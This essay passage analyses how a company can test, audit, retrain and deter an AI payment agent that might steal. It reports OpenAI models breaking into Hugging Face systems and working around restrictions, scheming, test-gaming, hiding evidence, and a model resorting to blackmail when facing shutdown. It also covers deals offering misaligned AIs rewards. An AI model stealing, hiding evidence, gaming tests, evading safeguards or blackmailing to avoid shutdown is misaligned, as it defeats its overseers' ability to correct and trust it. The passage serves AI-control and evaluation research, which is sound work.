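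OpenAI took similar steps in 2026 after some of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and closed it to its own researchers. It asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour independently. It also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. A company can make such delays less likely by deciding in advance which events will lead it to lower the limit.

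The next step is to find out whether the agent made an error, misread its instructions or meant to steal. One caught payment may prove little. If an honest agent would send money to a wrong account once in 1,000 tests, there is a 63% chance that it will do so at least once in 1,000 tests. The company can learn more by running the same case again with small changes:

| Explanation | What the reruns would probably show | What to fix |
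|---|---|---|
| Error | Mistakes continue when the agent has nothing to gain, and the money goes to all sorts of accounts | The agent's skills, or the checks on its work |
| Misread instructions | The behaviour stops once the instruction is clear | The instructions, and the agent's habit of guessing |
| Intent | The agent misbehaves when it stands to gain, and may hide what it did | Its access first, then its training |

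A single rerun is not enough to show whether a caught agent would defect again. When OpenAI replayed the failures of its long-running model, it noted that the model would not always repeat the same action, because of randomness and imperfect copies of the environment. If an agent steals in 5% of reruns, a company needs 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing another theft. An agent that has noticed the investigation may also behave well until it is over.

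METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents separately on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and on what it did to avoid detection. These ratings help a company decide how worried to be. An agent that paid the wrong account and then deleted the record is much more worrying than one that reported the payment.

An honest mistake can still be a serious fault. Pan's *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* discusses two reported incidents in which Claude agents attacked real targets on the internet during security tests. The agents sometimes seemed to think the targets were simulated. Anthropic described the incidents it had reported as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Pan replies that a model which readily forms such beliefs against strong evidence could do much worse for the same reason. By that standard, the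 company should ask whether its agent had good grounds for thinking the supplier was fake, rather than excuse it just because the belief was sincere.

The company also has to search the agent's past work. Random checks are a poor way to find rare thefts. If the agent has made 12,000 payments and 300 random audits find nothing wrong, there could still be about 120 thefts among them. It is better to start with payments that resemble the caught one, including those made by other copies of the agent, and then check all the largest payments. A person or an unrelated system should do the search, not another copy of the agent.

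### Training on the cases that tests catch

Training the agent on the case it failed until it passes does not favour honesty over recognising the test. Suppose the agent was caught stealing in a test that used a supplier with a brand-new website. It could pass from then on by never stealing, or by never stealing from suppliers with new websites, and both policies earn the same score. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* makes the general point that a passed test is consistent with many policies, some of which behave differently in real use.

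OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid this problem. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the models o3 and o4-mini to read a set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. They hoped the models would behave well because of the principles and not because they expected someone to check. They measured the effect by counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Other researchers had independently designed the tests, which covered more than 180 environments, to differ from the training.

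Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, about a 30-fold reduction. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT use, the training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two reductions are not strictly comparable, and it does not fully know why the second was smaller. One possible reason is that the training also made the models more aware of tests. The training probably did some good, but a company that looked only at the first results would have expected far more honesty than it got.

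Later work has made this harder to dismiss. In March 2026, OpenAI found that alignment training barely reduced how often o3 reasoned about graders in one impossible programming task, from 62.1% of samples to 58.3%. It suggested that when a model guesses wrongly what a test rewards, correcting the guess may be easier than changing the model's motives. OpenAI has also become much more cautious about fitting its models too closely to tests built from real use, though it still thinks those tests are worth running. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests seems to have come mostly from its alignment training.

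The best evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI's long-running model, which lost its access in 2026 after repeatedly working around restrictions. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle, so OpenAI's existing tests had missed the problem. OpenAI built new tests from these failures and reports that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempts to get round the safeguards.

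Part of the explanation seems to be that OpenAI had found a cause of the bad actions. The model was forgetting its instructions during long tasks, and training it to remember them kept its behaviour aligned for longer. This is good evidence that training on caught cases can correct forgetfulness and excessive persistence, but much weaker evidence that it can correct an agent that remembers its instructions and intends to break them.

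For the invoice agent, the company could train on half of the caught cases and hold back the rest for checking. If the agent improves only on the cases it trained on, it has learned only those cases. If it improves on all of them, the company should still try a new kind of test, because the held-back cases may reveal that they are tests in the same way. The company could also decide not to retrain, because catching the agent proves that the tests can detect some defections, and it would lose that reassurance by training the agent to pass them. It may be better to leave the agent on small invoices and give the main account to an unrelated model or a person.

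*Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* proposes a newer approach: training a model to give evaluators an accurate picture of how it behaves in real use, so that recognising a test no longer changes what it does. In one version, researchers train the model further on invented documents that describe this kind of cooperation. The paper reports closing 70–100% of the gap between test and real behaviour in five cases. With this approach, evaluators don't have to keep finding better ways to disguise tests as models get better at recognising them, but a model that wants to deceive its evaluators might learn to describe cooperation without practising it.

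### What an AI system has to lose

The deterrence calculations all depend on L, the agent's loss from being caught, which may be close to zero for an AI system. Fines and prison sentences deter people because nearly everyone values money and freedom. The company can retrain its agent, cut its access or shut it down, but these are losses only if the agent cares about them. An agent that wants to keep working would lose a lot if it were shut down, while one that expects its replacement to share its goals might lose almost nothing. Retraining is an especially odd penalty because the agent may no longer want what it has lost.

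If the company can't find anything the agent is afraid to lose, it could offer something. Suppose it promises a reward worth R to the agent, on the agent's own scale, as long as it never catches the agent stealing. An honest agent receives R. An agent that steals expects (1 − c) × (G + R) − c × L, so stealing pays only when

(1 − c) × G > c × (L + R).

The reward therefore has the same effect as increasing L. Even if L were zero, a reward worth 45,000 to the agent would lower the break-even share for a $5,000 theft from 100% to 10%.

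The company doesn't have to pay this for each invoice. It can hold back one reward for a whole year and pay it only after the audits are complete, so that every theft puts the whole reward at risk. The reward may also cost the company much less than it is worth to the agent, for example if the agent values computing time for a project of its own. But an agent that thinks it has already forfeited the reward has no reward left to lose, so the company should cut its access before telling it about the forfeit.

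Pan's *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* examines which AI systems such offers could influence. A system qualifies if it behaves better because of the offer and responds to whether people keep their side, even if its goals are inconsistent and it has little skill at planning. A system that mainly wants high scores may be satisfied with very little. One that wants lasting influence will ask for money or other resources, and giving it these could make it more dangerous later.

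Pan argues that a deal is worth making only if both sides gain enough and each can believe the other. A company can't promise a share of humanity's distant future, because it doesn't own one. If a little computing time would satisfy an AI system completely, withholding it may be morally wrong, but once the company gives that time unconditionally, it can't use it as a reward.

Rewards might also help with the search of past work. Pan suggests offering a model withdrawn from use resources later if it points out where its copies secretly sabotaged earlier work. The model has few other options by then, and people can check much of what it reveals immediately. The developer should reward only evidence it can confirm, or it will encourage honest agents to invent confessions. Stastny and colleagues made a similar proposal in *Making deals with early schemers*, but expected that AI systems strong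 enough to seize power would refuse. Low limits should make an agent more willing to accept, because they leave it less to gain by keeping quiet.

### Objections to testing by deception

Some critics think tests of this kind cause the misconduct observed in them. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a UK AI Security Institute report, which found that many such studies relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. The institute compared them to 1970s research that overstated how well chimpanzees could use sign language. In one well-known experiment by Anthropic, a model found emails showing that a fictional user planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers blocked milder responses one after another until the model resorted to blackmail.

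Aengus Lynch, who led that experiment, told Transformer that the researchers had set out to produce a shocking demonstration. That is a fair defence if the aim is to show that something can happen, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that people easily misread findings from staged conditions. A company deciding whether to trust its agent should offer temptations no stronger than those in its real work and always leave an honest way to finish the job, as OpenAI did in its office tasks. It should also run the same invoices without the temptation, to tell theft from ordinary error.

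A related objection is that it is unfair to penalise an agent for something it would never have done outside the test. This objection is strong in criminal law, because a conviction harms someone who might otherwise have stayed honest. But lowering an agent's spending limit is a precaution, and a company may reasonably take precautions on weaker evidence than it would need for a punishment. The objection is stronger against retraining. If the agent stole only in a bizarre scenario, training on that scenario may teach it about bizarre scenarios without changing how it behaves in its daily work. The objection would be stronger still if AI systems have interests that a penalty can harm.

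The most important practical objection is that if a developer often deceives its models, they may not believe it when it tells the truth. Suppose the developer has tested its agent with false promises so often that the agent gives any new promise a one in ten chance of being genuine. A reward of 45,000 is then worth only 4,500 to the agent, which weakens the deterrent the tests were meant to support. With L at zero, the test share needed to deter a $5,000 theft rises from 10% to 53%.

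The company can limit the damage by inventing suppliers and invoices for its tests but never making false promises. It has announced that it runs tests, so running one breaks no promise. It could also reserve a channel for statements about how it will treat the agent and never use that channel in a test. It must not use the channel to confirm that a payment is real, because the agent would then know when it could steal without being in a test.

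The agent may still doubt that messages sent through the channel are honest. Pan notes that developers could train a model on false versions of the passwords that people might use to prove their honesty to it, and a model that knows this has reason to distrust a genuine password. Pan therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon over promises about the distant future. The company could start by delivering small rewards within days, so that the agent has some evidence that the company keeps its promises when it later offers something larger.
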